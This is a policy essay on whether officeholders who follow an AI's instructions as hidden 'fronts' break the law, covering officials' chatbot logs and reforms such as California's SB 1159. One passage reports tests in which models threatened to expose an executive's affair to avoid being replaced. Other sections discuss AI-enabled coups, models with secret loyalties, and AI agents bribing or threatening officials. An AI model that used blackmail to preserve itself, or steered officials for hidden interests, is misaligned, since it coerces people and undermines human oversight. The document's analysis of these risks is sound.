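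Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, a person can become a foreign agent, even without pay, by doing political work at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, such as a government, a party or a company abroad. A separate statute makes it a crime for a member of Congress to be such an agent. If a foreign ministry wrote Aster's instructions and the member knew it, following them without pay might be enough for prosecutors to charge her. If she didn't know, prosecutors would struggle to show that she had broken the law wilfully, and the ministry's staff would probably be out of their reach. An AI from abroad that nobody there was directing would not be a foreign principal.

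Britain's equivalent scheme, which started in July 2025, requires people to register if a foreign power directs them to carry out political influence work in the UK. Its general rules apply to states, so a foreign AI company acting on its own behalf would usually fall outside them.

### Bribes and threats

A US official commits bribery by corruptly accepting anything of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 similarly requires "a financial or other advantage". Keane pays for the advice she receives, and she would get it however she voted.

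If Aster's supporters offered to fund her next campaign for as long as she obeyed, the offer would look much more like a bribe, although an odd one, because they wouldn't know in advance which votes they were buying. In the United States, routing the money through her neighbours would also be a straw-donor offence.

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency account might also pay Keane itself. That would probably not protect her, because both countries define the offence of taking a bribe by what the official accepts and why. She could be guilty even if prosecutors had nobody to charge with paying the bribe. They would look for whoever funded the agent, and would need to show that this person intended the payment or at least went along with it.

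Keeping the arrangement secret also makes her easier to threaten. Someone at the developer, or a thief, could obtain her chat history and threaten to publish it unless she voted a certain way. Texas makes it a crime to influence a public servant's decisions through coercion. In England, blackmail requires a demand that aims at a gain or loss in money or property, so a threat over a planning application could meet that condition more easily than one over a street name.

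An AI agent might make such a threat without anyone asking it to. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Software can't commit any of these offences, and an operator who neither wanted nor expected the threat would have a good defence.

### What officials' chat records have shown

None of these regimes requires Keane to disclose what she and Aster exchange, but freedom of information law sometimes does. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, confirms that when staff at a public authority use AI for work, people can request the prompts and the output. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* says the same is true in North Carolina, because the prompt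 is a record that the official made and the answer is one that she received. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public should also learn about the data and programming behind an answer, just as it may learn which humans helped shape a policy.

Freedom of information laws cover officials better than they cover elected members. In Britain, elected representatives are not public authorities, so they don't have to answer requests, according to the ICO's *What about requests for MPs’ correspondence?* Aldermere's council would have to search any records Keane held on its behalf, but those probably don't include her private thinking about how to vote. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress.

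Ministers are easier to reach with information requests because they run departments. In January 2025, someone asked for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used the chatbot. DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows that his department refused because separating his official chats from his personal ones would have cost more than the £600 limit. The department suggested asking only for the official chats, and DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) shows that it released them on March 11. The Independent, citing records obtained by New Scientist, reported that Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what "quantum" meant and which podcasts he should appear on, much as a minister might ask a research assistant.

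Three days after the release, someone requested the official chats of four other ministers in the department, and DSIT (2025) refused, saying the work would be "grossly oppressive".

The reporter Nate Sanford requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State and received thousands of pages. In *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) found that a staff member in Everett had typed a three-sentence prompt and got back a complete letter urging a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. The letter went to him under the name of the mayor, Cassie Franklin. It did not mention AI, although the city's guidance called for a label on AI-generated material released for policy decisions. Franklin could not remember whether anyone had told her that ChatGPT wrote the letter, but she was comfortable with her staff using AI.

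The logs came from nearly every department in Everett and Bellingham, but none came from an elected official. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for her work. She wasn't logged in, so the chats weren't saved. She considered that work "transitory", a kind of record that officials don't have to keep, and said she now makes sure to log in.

The fullest record yet published comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching when he wrote, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions since November 2023.

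In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another county's draft rules for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute and later wrote most of the final text, including the standards for water and noise. The city council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later. One member praised whoever had put it together, without knowing who that was. Spell later used ChatGPT to answer residents angry about a rezoning plan for a technology park. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he had not held the public hearing that state law required, and that he asked the chatbot to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law".

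Spell is an appointed official who chose the task and the model text, so he wasn't acting as a front when he ordered the draft. The three council members come closer to being fronts, because they used their formal authority to enact rules that a chatbot had largely written, and at least one of them seems not to have known it. But they could still have rejected or amended the ordinance, just as they could a clerk's draft.

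Kingsland is unusual more for its detailed records than for its use of AI. *GovChat* collected 3,216 chat threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions between 2023 and 2026. About a fifth concerned policy analysis, and 19% of the chatbots' legal citations contained errors. The researchers also found officials handing over value judgments to the chatbots. Forbidding a chatbot does not reliably prevent its use. Seattle had not authorised ChatGPT, but logs showed that some employees tried it anyway, according to OPB's *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* (2026).

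### What a chat log can prove

If a reporter obtained Keane's chats and found that she had consulted Aster before 200 votes and followed its advice every time, Keane could reply that its reasons had persuaded her each time. A single message in which she called a proposal a mistake and then agreed to vote for it would be much stronger evidence, because it would show what she did when she and the AI disagreed. The message would also help anyone challenging the vote in an English court.

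*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, offers a way to grade this kind of dependence. At its moderate level, a user regularly asks what to do rather than how to think about a choice, typically three or more times in one conversation. Someone could grade officials' logs in the same way, but the grades would only describe what the officials asked for, because a log normally ends before the official acts on the answer.

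The Washington records show how misleading that can be. An Everett employee had ChatGPT write a speech for the mayor, but a video of the event shows that her speech only vaguely resembled it. Staff there also asked ChatGPT where to put a light-rail station. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) reports that in such cases it often wasn't clear whether staff relied on the advice or were just testing the software.

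Logs are better at exposing someone who uses a chatbot for her own ends than at exposing a front, because she states what she wants in her prompts. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* describes a Bellingham employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favour a particular company for a city contract, which led to an investigation. A front who only asks Aster how to vote reveals much less about herself.

A search that finds no sign of AI use proves little. The Scottish Government found no attempts by its ministers to reach ChatGPT from government devices, but its *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* notes that it keeps access logs for only six months. Those logs also would not include a minister's own phone. In answer to another request, the government said it had no transcripts because ministers had confirmed that they didn't use such tools for official business. That may well be true, but a minister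 hiding her use of an AI would have given the same answer.

### AI systems loyal to someone else

One concern is that a person or company could use AI to gain power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wanted to seize a state has so far needed help from many people, who could refuse, whereas advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials without refusing. The paper, which Davidson discusses in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), identifies three dangers: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, developers could build systems with secret loyalties, and a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself.

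Much of this concerns armies and weapons, which don't depend on winning elections. For elected office, secret loyalties matter more than hidden fronts, because a hidden front controls only one vote, which seldom decides anything. If 40 MPs from several parties relied on the same model, and its developer had trained it to favour the developer's interests, they would vote as a bloc on the questions the developer cared about. None of them would have made a deal or known about the others. The registers would show nothing unusual, because there would be no payments or lobbying to record.

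This would be hard to do. The engineers who trained the model could leak the plan, and MPs who used rival models would get different answers. Journalists could put the same questions to the model and publish what they found. Auditors could also test for the bias, which is why Davidson and his co-authors want independent audits. These safeguards would be weaker if the developer gave officials their own version of the model, because outsiders could not use it.

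### Judgment lost by degrees

The other account comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because states need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this dependence may matter even more than elections. Even a totalitarian state needs humans to run its security services. If AI took over most of this work, governments would have less reason to care what people want, and institutions could drift away from human interests without anyone planning it.

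Most of that argument is about economies and whole states, and one councillor's chatbot has little bearing on it, but the part about staff applies to elected office. A mayor who wants something foolish has to get it past the people who draft it, and they can object, delay or talk to a reporter. If software drafts it instead, she loses those objections. She may also lose the habit of forming her own view first. Hsieh connects Kingsland to this idea, and Franklin's drone letter fits it too.

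*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose influence. The criticism is fair, because people who notice that they are losing influence can vote, strike or legislate to get it back. It is harder to say whether they would notice in time. A council that came to rely on AI drafts over ten years might never have to decide whether to hand over control.

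The Washington logs give some support to both sides. ChatGPT introduced many errors into draft documents, but staff corrected most of them. In one case, it summarised 29 public comments on Everett's growth plan as worried about rapid development. An employee read the comments, found them mostly supportive of new housing and told ChatGPT to try again. The employee was still doing the job properly, which took the time to read every comment and the confidence to trust their own reading over the summary.

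### What holds a front back

A sceptic would say that other people limit any officeholder, whoever or whatever advises her. In Britain, parties are probably the strongest limit. If Tom Hallam followed Aster's output and voted against his party, the whips who manage its MPs would demand an explanation, and if he kept doing it he could lose his place in the party. If he always voted with the party, Aster would have no effect on those votes. It could still influence his votes when the party gives no instruction, and the questions and amendments he chooses for himself. An independent councillor like Keane has more freedom, but she still needs a majority of her colleagues to agree with her.

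Staff and colleagues also check the work. Everett's council approved a city plan that included long passages from ChatGPT, and Franklin told Sanford that this did not worry her because "so many people" oversee such a document. The published version does not appear to contain factual errors. Carelessness also exposes people. Wilkins writes that Representative Anna Paulina Luna's use of Claude on a defence bill came out in 2026 because the chatbot's advice appeared in the public record along with the text.

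Elections are a weaker check on a hidden front than they seem. Voters can remove Keane if they dislike her votes, but they can't object to Aster's hidden role in her decisions. If Aster recommends popular policies, Keane may win again.

Keane can also stop obeying Aster whenever she likes. In one respect this is easier for her than for a declared front, who would have to break a public promise and explain why. Nobody would know she had ever done it, unless she had promised somebody privately or someone had a record of her chats. But she would first have to notice that Aster's advice had gone wrong, which becomes less likely the longer she goes without checking it.

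These limits are good reasons not to fear a single hidden front on a council of 30. They are less reassuring if Keane's colleagues, their staff and the local reporter all ask the model she uses about the agenda before the meeting. They would all get the same advice as Keane, so her votes would look like common sense to them.

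## What reforms have been passed or proposed, and would they work?

No known law forbids an officeholder to follow an AI's instructions. Legislators have focused on AI systems that act in their own name, with measures that deny them legal personhood, status as "members of the public" whom officials must answer, or a right to free speech. These measures would help keep Aster itself off Aldermere's council, but election law already does that. They would not stop Ruth Keane from taking the seat and voting as Aster directs, whether or not she told the voters. A few would hinder AI-run organisations.

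### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood, and legislators in at least four other states have introduced bills.

| State | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | The general definition of "person" in state law excludes AI | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Government bodies may neither grant legal personhood to AI nor recognise it | Enacted 2024 |
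| Ohio, HB 469 | Declares AI nonsentient, denies it personhood, and bars it from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager | Introduced 2025 |
| Tennessee, HB 849 and SB 837 | Exclude AI from the legal meaning of "person" | Introduced |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Denies AI legal personhood | Introduced |
| Missouri, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act | Similar to Ohio's bill | Introduced |

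Legislators probably weren't thinking about elections when they passed the first three laws. All three list AI with animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's also lists plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. The laws look mainly like a response to campaigners who had been asking governments to recognise rivers and lakes as legal persons.

Tennessee's bills are more relevant, because their sponsors cite chatbots on ballots. But a similar law would have changed nothing in Cheyenne, where Laramie County had already ruled that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter. Victor Miller, as a natural person, could still have run under his full name and promised to let VIC make every decision.

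An AI with a human front does not need legal personhood. Keane supplies the nationality, the signature and the raised hand, while Aster only makes recommendations that she has decided to follow. A law declaring that AI systems are not persons would still let her consult Aster before every decision and do as it recommends.

The laws are still useful as a precaution. Idaho's law would stop a court or agency from treating an AI system as a legal person. But personhood is only the first of several steps toward eligibility for office, and a later legislature could repeal the law.

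Utah's law and Ohio's bill might also affect companies that have no human members, such as the ones Shawn Bayern describes. The legal person in that arrangement is the company, not its software, so Utah's law does not obviously apply. But a Utah judge who already found the arrangement absurd could add that enforcing it would amount to recognising an AI as a person. Ohio's bill deals with companies more directly, by barring an AI from being a manager. Quillon Storage, the invented company that follows Aster in everything, could comply by naming its human member as manager, and he would keep approving whatever Aster selected.

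### How California's SB 1159 lost its campaign-money clause

In June 2025 the air pollution authority for much of Southern California was considering fees on gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, generated at least 20,000 emails against the plan, which the authority's board voted down. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) reports that when staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had sent nothing.

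Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 the following February to stop AI agents from flooding public bodies with comments and records requests. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) points out that an agent could file thousands of records requests in an afternoon, and officials might have a legal duty to answer every one. Under the bill, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in six state laws would not include "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, robots, or other nonhuman entities".

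Five of the six laws deal with public records, open meetings, regulations and environmental review. The sixth, the Political Reform Act of 1974, governs campaign money and lobbying in California, but it was removed from SB 1159. If it had stayed in, the bill would have been a rare attempt to write AI into campaign-finance law.

The phrase "other nonhuman entities" caused a problem because companies and campaign committees are nonhuman entities too, and the Political Reform Act counts them as persons so that it can regulate them. On April 30, 2026, staff at the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the Act, warned that the bill probably needed amending so that it did not "inadvertently affect duties and authority" under the Act (FPPC's *May 2026 Legislative Update* (2026)). Read literally, the bill might have meant that a company that bought political advertisements was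 no longer a "person" with a duty to report them. A court could have avoided that result because the bill covered only terms for those who "engage with governmental agencies", but the wording still gave companies grounds to argue for it.

Four days later, the Senate passed the bill 38–0 with the clause still in it. The title of that version, as recorded by BillTrack50 (2026), lists section 82047, where the Political Reform Act defines "person". Cabaldon amended the bill on June 9. By the time an Assembly committee considered it two weeks later, the title no longer listed the Political Reform Act, and two laws on legislative records and coastal development had been added. In August, *Legislative Update*, by the FPPC's lawyer Lindsey Nakano (2026), no longer included SB 1159 among the bills that concerned the commission.

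The governor signed it on September 30. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), does not amend the Political Reform Act at all.

None of the committee analyses explains why Cabaldon dropped the clause. The most likely reason is the FPPC's warning, which came less than six weeks before the amendment and identified a fault that removing the clause would fix. Because voters created the Political Reform Act by ballot initiative, legislators need a two-thirds majority to amend it, but Cabaldon is very unlikely to have dropped the clause to reach that majority. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records seven committee and floor votes on the bill, and nobody voted against it in any of them.

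Californians may not have lost much, because excluding AI from the "persons" covered by campaign-finance law could leave nobody with a duty to report what software spends. Federal law may already have this gap. Being a "person" in campaign-finance law mostly brings duties, such as reporting what one spends. Excluding AI makes more sense in a public records law, where it denies AI a privilege, such as the right to demand a document. A more useful clause would have attributed an AI's political spending to whoever set it up or operates it.

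The Public Records Act, one of the amended laws, still contains the troublesome words. It now counts corporations as persons in one sentence and excludes "other nonhuman entities" in the next, and a newspaper company fits both descriptions. Judges will presumably let it continue requesting documents, but the slip shows how easily a sentence written to exclude software can exclude something else by accident.

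### What SB 1159 would do about Aster

SB 1159 does not change California's rules on who may stand for office. If a legislature excludes AI from "person" in some laws, a lawyer might infer that it meant to include AI in all the others. The bill expressly rules out that inference, so Aster's supporters could not cite the bill to claim that the election code lets software stand for office.

The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, also has a new section that forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a human being has attended a hearing, sent in information or otherwise dealt with a government agency. This would seem to cover an invented candidate such as Aster Green, if supporters used Aster to fill in her papers and answer the clerk's questions. Keane would be as safe in California as in Aldermere, because she is a real person who attends the meetings and cast the vote recorded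 in the minutes.

The law also protects people who use AI to take part in government themselves, if they do so at roughly the volume of an ordinary human. Legislators added this protection for people with disabilities and others who find it hard to write to officials. A councillor who casts one vote on each item is well within the volume limit.

The law does more to regulate organisations. Aldermere Forward, the party that Aster runs, could not legally send a Californian council 5,000 AI-written objections in residents' names without their knowledge. California already barred lobbyists from faking public support for a measure or writing to officials in a fictitious name. According to Nakano, a second law, AB 1736, which the governor signed in July, extends that ban to the organisations that employ lobbyists. These rules limit how an AI-run group may pressure officeholders, but they do not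 cover an officeholder who already obeys the group.

A 2018 California statute forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote in an election. It would cover a chatbot that posed as a human volunteer for Keane, but not Aster's advice to Keane herself, because she knows that Aster is an AI.

*SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's review of the law, observes that no government agency was already treating AI as a person, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have".

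The opponents worried mainly about enforcement. The First Amendment Coalition asked how an official could tell that a request came from an AI without interrogating the person who sent it, and feared that reporters who use AI to draft requests to many agencies would stop sending them. The campaign group Oakland Privacy did not want Californians to worry that the newest response to unwelcome speech would be "you're not human, you're an AI".

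This objection would be even stronger against a rule on fronts. An agency can telephone a commenter to check that she exists, but a call to Keane would not tell an election official whether she thinks for herself. If he could act on his doubts anyway, he could use them against any candidate he disliked.

### Minnesota's free-speech amendment

On March 4, 2026, Minnesota senators introduced SF 4114, a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Voters would have decided in November whether to state that AI "does not have the right to free speech" (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). The amendment would have added a sentence to that effect to the clause that protects speech, writing and publication (track.mn, *SF4114*).

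Erin Maye Quade, who sponsored the Minnesota measure, was thinking of chatbots that harm children. After a Florida teenager's suicide, his family sued Character.AI, blaming its chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. A federal court did not accept the argument, and the parties later settled. Maye Quade wanted to ensure that no company could use Minnesota's constitution for the same defence.

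John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that AI "isn't an independent speaker". He argued that people use it to write and research, as they use a printing press or a camera, and keep their rights when using it. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that state constitutions have traditionally given people more liberty than the federal one, but this amendment would take some away.

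The clause's wording strengthens Coleman's point. Minnesota's constitution already gives freedom of speech to "all persons", and an AI system is not a person, so the new sentence would change nothing if it only denied that right to software. Judges usually assume that an amendment is meant to change something, and the most obvious remaining change would be to weaken protection for people who speak with AI's help. A sentence confirming that those people keep their rights would have dealt with much of the objection.

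The amendment would have made little difference to Keane. Her promise to obey Aster is her own speech, and so is a leaflet that Aster wrote and she chose to hand out. Even if a Minnesota court had disagreed, the First Amendment would still have applied, because a state cannot reduce federal rights by amending its own constitution. The state amendment might have mattered more to a company with no human members, which would have found it harder to claim under state law that someone was speaking through its advertisements.

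SF 4114 seems to have died in committee. As of late June, LegiPlex's *Minnesota Senate Bill SF4114* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its introduction, and the legislature's regular session had ended in May.

### Limits on AI drafting

A California amendment reported in December 2026 targets AI-drafted legislation. A similar measure would address cases like the one in Kingsland, Georgia, where three council members passed rules for data centres that ChatGPT had largely written. Drafting is a real source of influence, because whoever writes the first draft settles many details that nobody later questions.

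A ban on AI-drafted bills would not stop officeholders from acting as fronts, since Keane could still vote as Aster directs on a bill written entirely by humans. The ban would also be difficult to enforce. If a legislator's aide asks a chatbot for a list of options and then writes the clause herself, it is hard to say who drafted it, and an aide trying to evade the ban could retype the text. Small councils would have the best case against a strict rule, since many cannot afford a lawyer to do the drafting. Requiring a named human to explain each clause in public would preserve more of the useful help from AI, and it would have given Kingsland's council someone to question.

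### Rules aimed at the front

No legislature is known to have considered a bill against human fronts for AI, so the rules below are suggestions. None has a known sponsor, and each is based on an existing law on another subject. The list omits a rule that all candidates must be human because it would not exclude Keane, who is human.

The mildest reform would be a disclosure rule requiring every candidate to state on the nomination form whether they have promised to follow an AI system's instructions when using the powers of the office. A declared front would answer yes, and voters who had missed her leaflets could learn this from the published form. A hidden front who had made a promise to Aster's supporters would have to admit it or lie. A false statement on a nomination paper is already a crime in England, so prosecutors there would have a specific offence to charge if she lied. But a candidate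 who had made no such promise and simply intended to do what Aster recommended could truthfully answer no.

American courts would ask whether the question was fair. In *Cook v. Gralike*, the US Supreme Court struck down labels that Missouri wanted to print beside candidates' names. A question that every candidate answers in her own words, away from the ballot, is easier to defend. But the Court has also limited forced disclosure. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it stopped California from making charities report their major donors to the state, because the state demanded far more information than it needed. A state also could not bar a candidate for Congress because of her answer, since that would add to the qualifications set by the Constitution.

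The form's wording would also cause problems. If it asked about instructions from anyone, most candidates would have to consider whether their party's whips count. Most Republicans in Congress have signed a pledge to oppose tax increases, which commits them on a whole class of votes. If the form asked only about AI, a candidate could complain that it singled out her adviser while ignoring a rival who takes orders from a donor. The best reply is that voters can roughly predict how a candidate will vote from party loyalty or a tax pledge, but not from a promise to obey Aster.

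A stronger rule would require every member to decide each vote personally. English judges have developed a similar rule for councillors, and after *Carrigan* an American state could probably impose one on local officials without violating their freedom of speech. It is the only rule discussed here that would make Keane's arrangement unlawful whether or not she kept it secret.

It is also the easiest to abuse. Nobody can see whether Keane considered the library closure for an hour or a second, so people would tend to accuse their political enemies. A councillor who reads Aster's summary because the council's own report runs to 400 pages would be a target, though she may be better informed than colleagues who read neither. If members could lose their seats for breaking the duty, a majority could use it to remove dissenters, as Georgia's House tried to use the oath of office to keep out Julian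 Bond.

Legislators could reduce this danger by regulating commitments rather than states of mind. They could void any agreement to vote as an AI directs, as the French constitution does with binding mandates, and make it an offence to pay for one. Aster's supporters could then not lawfully pay Keane for her obedience, though she could still obey without payment.

A record-keeping rule would help enforce the other rules. Public records laws already cover many staff chats with AI, but they often don't cover those of elected members. A legislature could require members to keep any exchange in which they ask an AI how to use a power of their office, and let a court or an ethics commissioner inspect it when there is evidence of a breach. The commissioner might find the rare message in which Keane calls a proposal a mistake but agrees to vote for it.

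Members would reply that they need somewhere to think aloud. A councillor might ask a chatbot whether a constituent's complaint about abuse is plausible, or admit that she does not understand the budget. If she expected a newspaper to print those words, she might stop asking and vote on the budget anyway. Inspecting the records in private, with a high threshold for publication, would partly address this objection. A member determined to hide her reliance on a model could still use one on her own laptop and keep no records.

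### Borrowing the shadow director

Company law has long dealt with people who control a company through someone else. A businessman whom a court has banned from running companies might put his brother-in-law on the board and tell him what to sign. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, the businessman is a shadow director, meaning someone on whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act". Many of a director's legal duties then apply to him, even though he isn't listed as a director. The Act exempts professional advice, so an accountant does not become a shadow director just because the board follows her advice.

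The test is attractive for election law because it depends on habit and does not require a contract, a payment or a lobbyist, all of which a hidden front can do without. In *Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that the directors need not be mere puppets, and that advice can count as a direction if the board is used to acting on it. If Keane had followed Aster on 200 votes in a row, a similar test would treat her as accustomed to doing so, and a court would not have to determine what she was thinking during any particular vote.

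The first problem in adapting shadow director law is that shadow directors are persons. The law makes the human or company directing a board answer for what the board does, but Aster cannot pay damages or obey a ban. If Keane subscribes to a public chatbot and decides by herself to obey it, there may be no person directing her. The developer's engineers have never heard of Aldermere, so it would be absurd to make them answer for her votes.

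The rule would also need an exemption for political parties, because an MP who votes with the whips for 20 years is accustomed to act on their instructions, and no legislature would outlaw party discipline. Aldermere Forward is a party, so Aster could use the exemption to direct its councillors, with a human officer signing the instructions.

Investigators would also lack the evidence that makes the rule work for companies. When a British company collapses, a liquidator can question the people who ran it and takes over its records, which often include emails from the person secretly directing it. A council does not go into liquidation when it makes a bad decision, and any instructions Keane received may be on her own phone rather than in the council's files.

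The shadow director rule fits best where a human uses AI to steer officeholders. If a developer trained its AI to favour new data centres, and 40 MPs habitually followed the AI's advice, the developer would look much like a shadow director. Existing lobbying and bribery laws might not cover the developer, because it neither paid nor contacted anyone. A political version of the rule could require anyone who knowingly directs an officeholder's decisions through software to register, and could punish those who do so in secret. It would have to require knowledge, because otherwise every company whose product gave a councillor bad advice would be at risk of breaking it.

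### A human in charge of the money

Congress could model a reform on the campaign spending rule that keeps foreign nationals out of decisions about American elections. It could forbid committees and companies to let an AI direct or take part in those decisions. No known federal bill would do this.

A ban that broad would cover nearly every modern campaign. Advertising platforms use machine learning to decide who sees an ad and how to divide a budget among its versions, so AI helps direct the spending whenever a campaign buys ads online. Congress could narrow the ban to choosing which candidates to support. But then a treasurer who asked a chatbot for ten promising candidates, and supported all ten, would have to prove that she had made the choice herself. She could also argue that the First Amendment protects her right to take advice from any source she trusts. Congress could not rely on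 the reasoning behind the foreign-national rule, because she is American.

Legislators could instead require a human who can overrule the software. Wyoming has such a rule for its special class of algorithmic companies, which must dissolve if no natural person controls them. *How to Count AIs* suggests A-corps, which would likewise tie an AI-run company to human owners. Extending Wyoming's rule to every company that spends on elections would exclude Bayern's memberless companies. Quillon would comply because its one member can overrule Aster, even though he never does.

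A disclosure rule would probably survive a court challenge more easily than a ban. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld the rules that make companies report their political spending. The form that Quillon files with the Federal Election Commission could include a question about whether an automated system chose the candidates. Quillon's human member would then have to disclose Aster's role or lie on the form.
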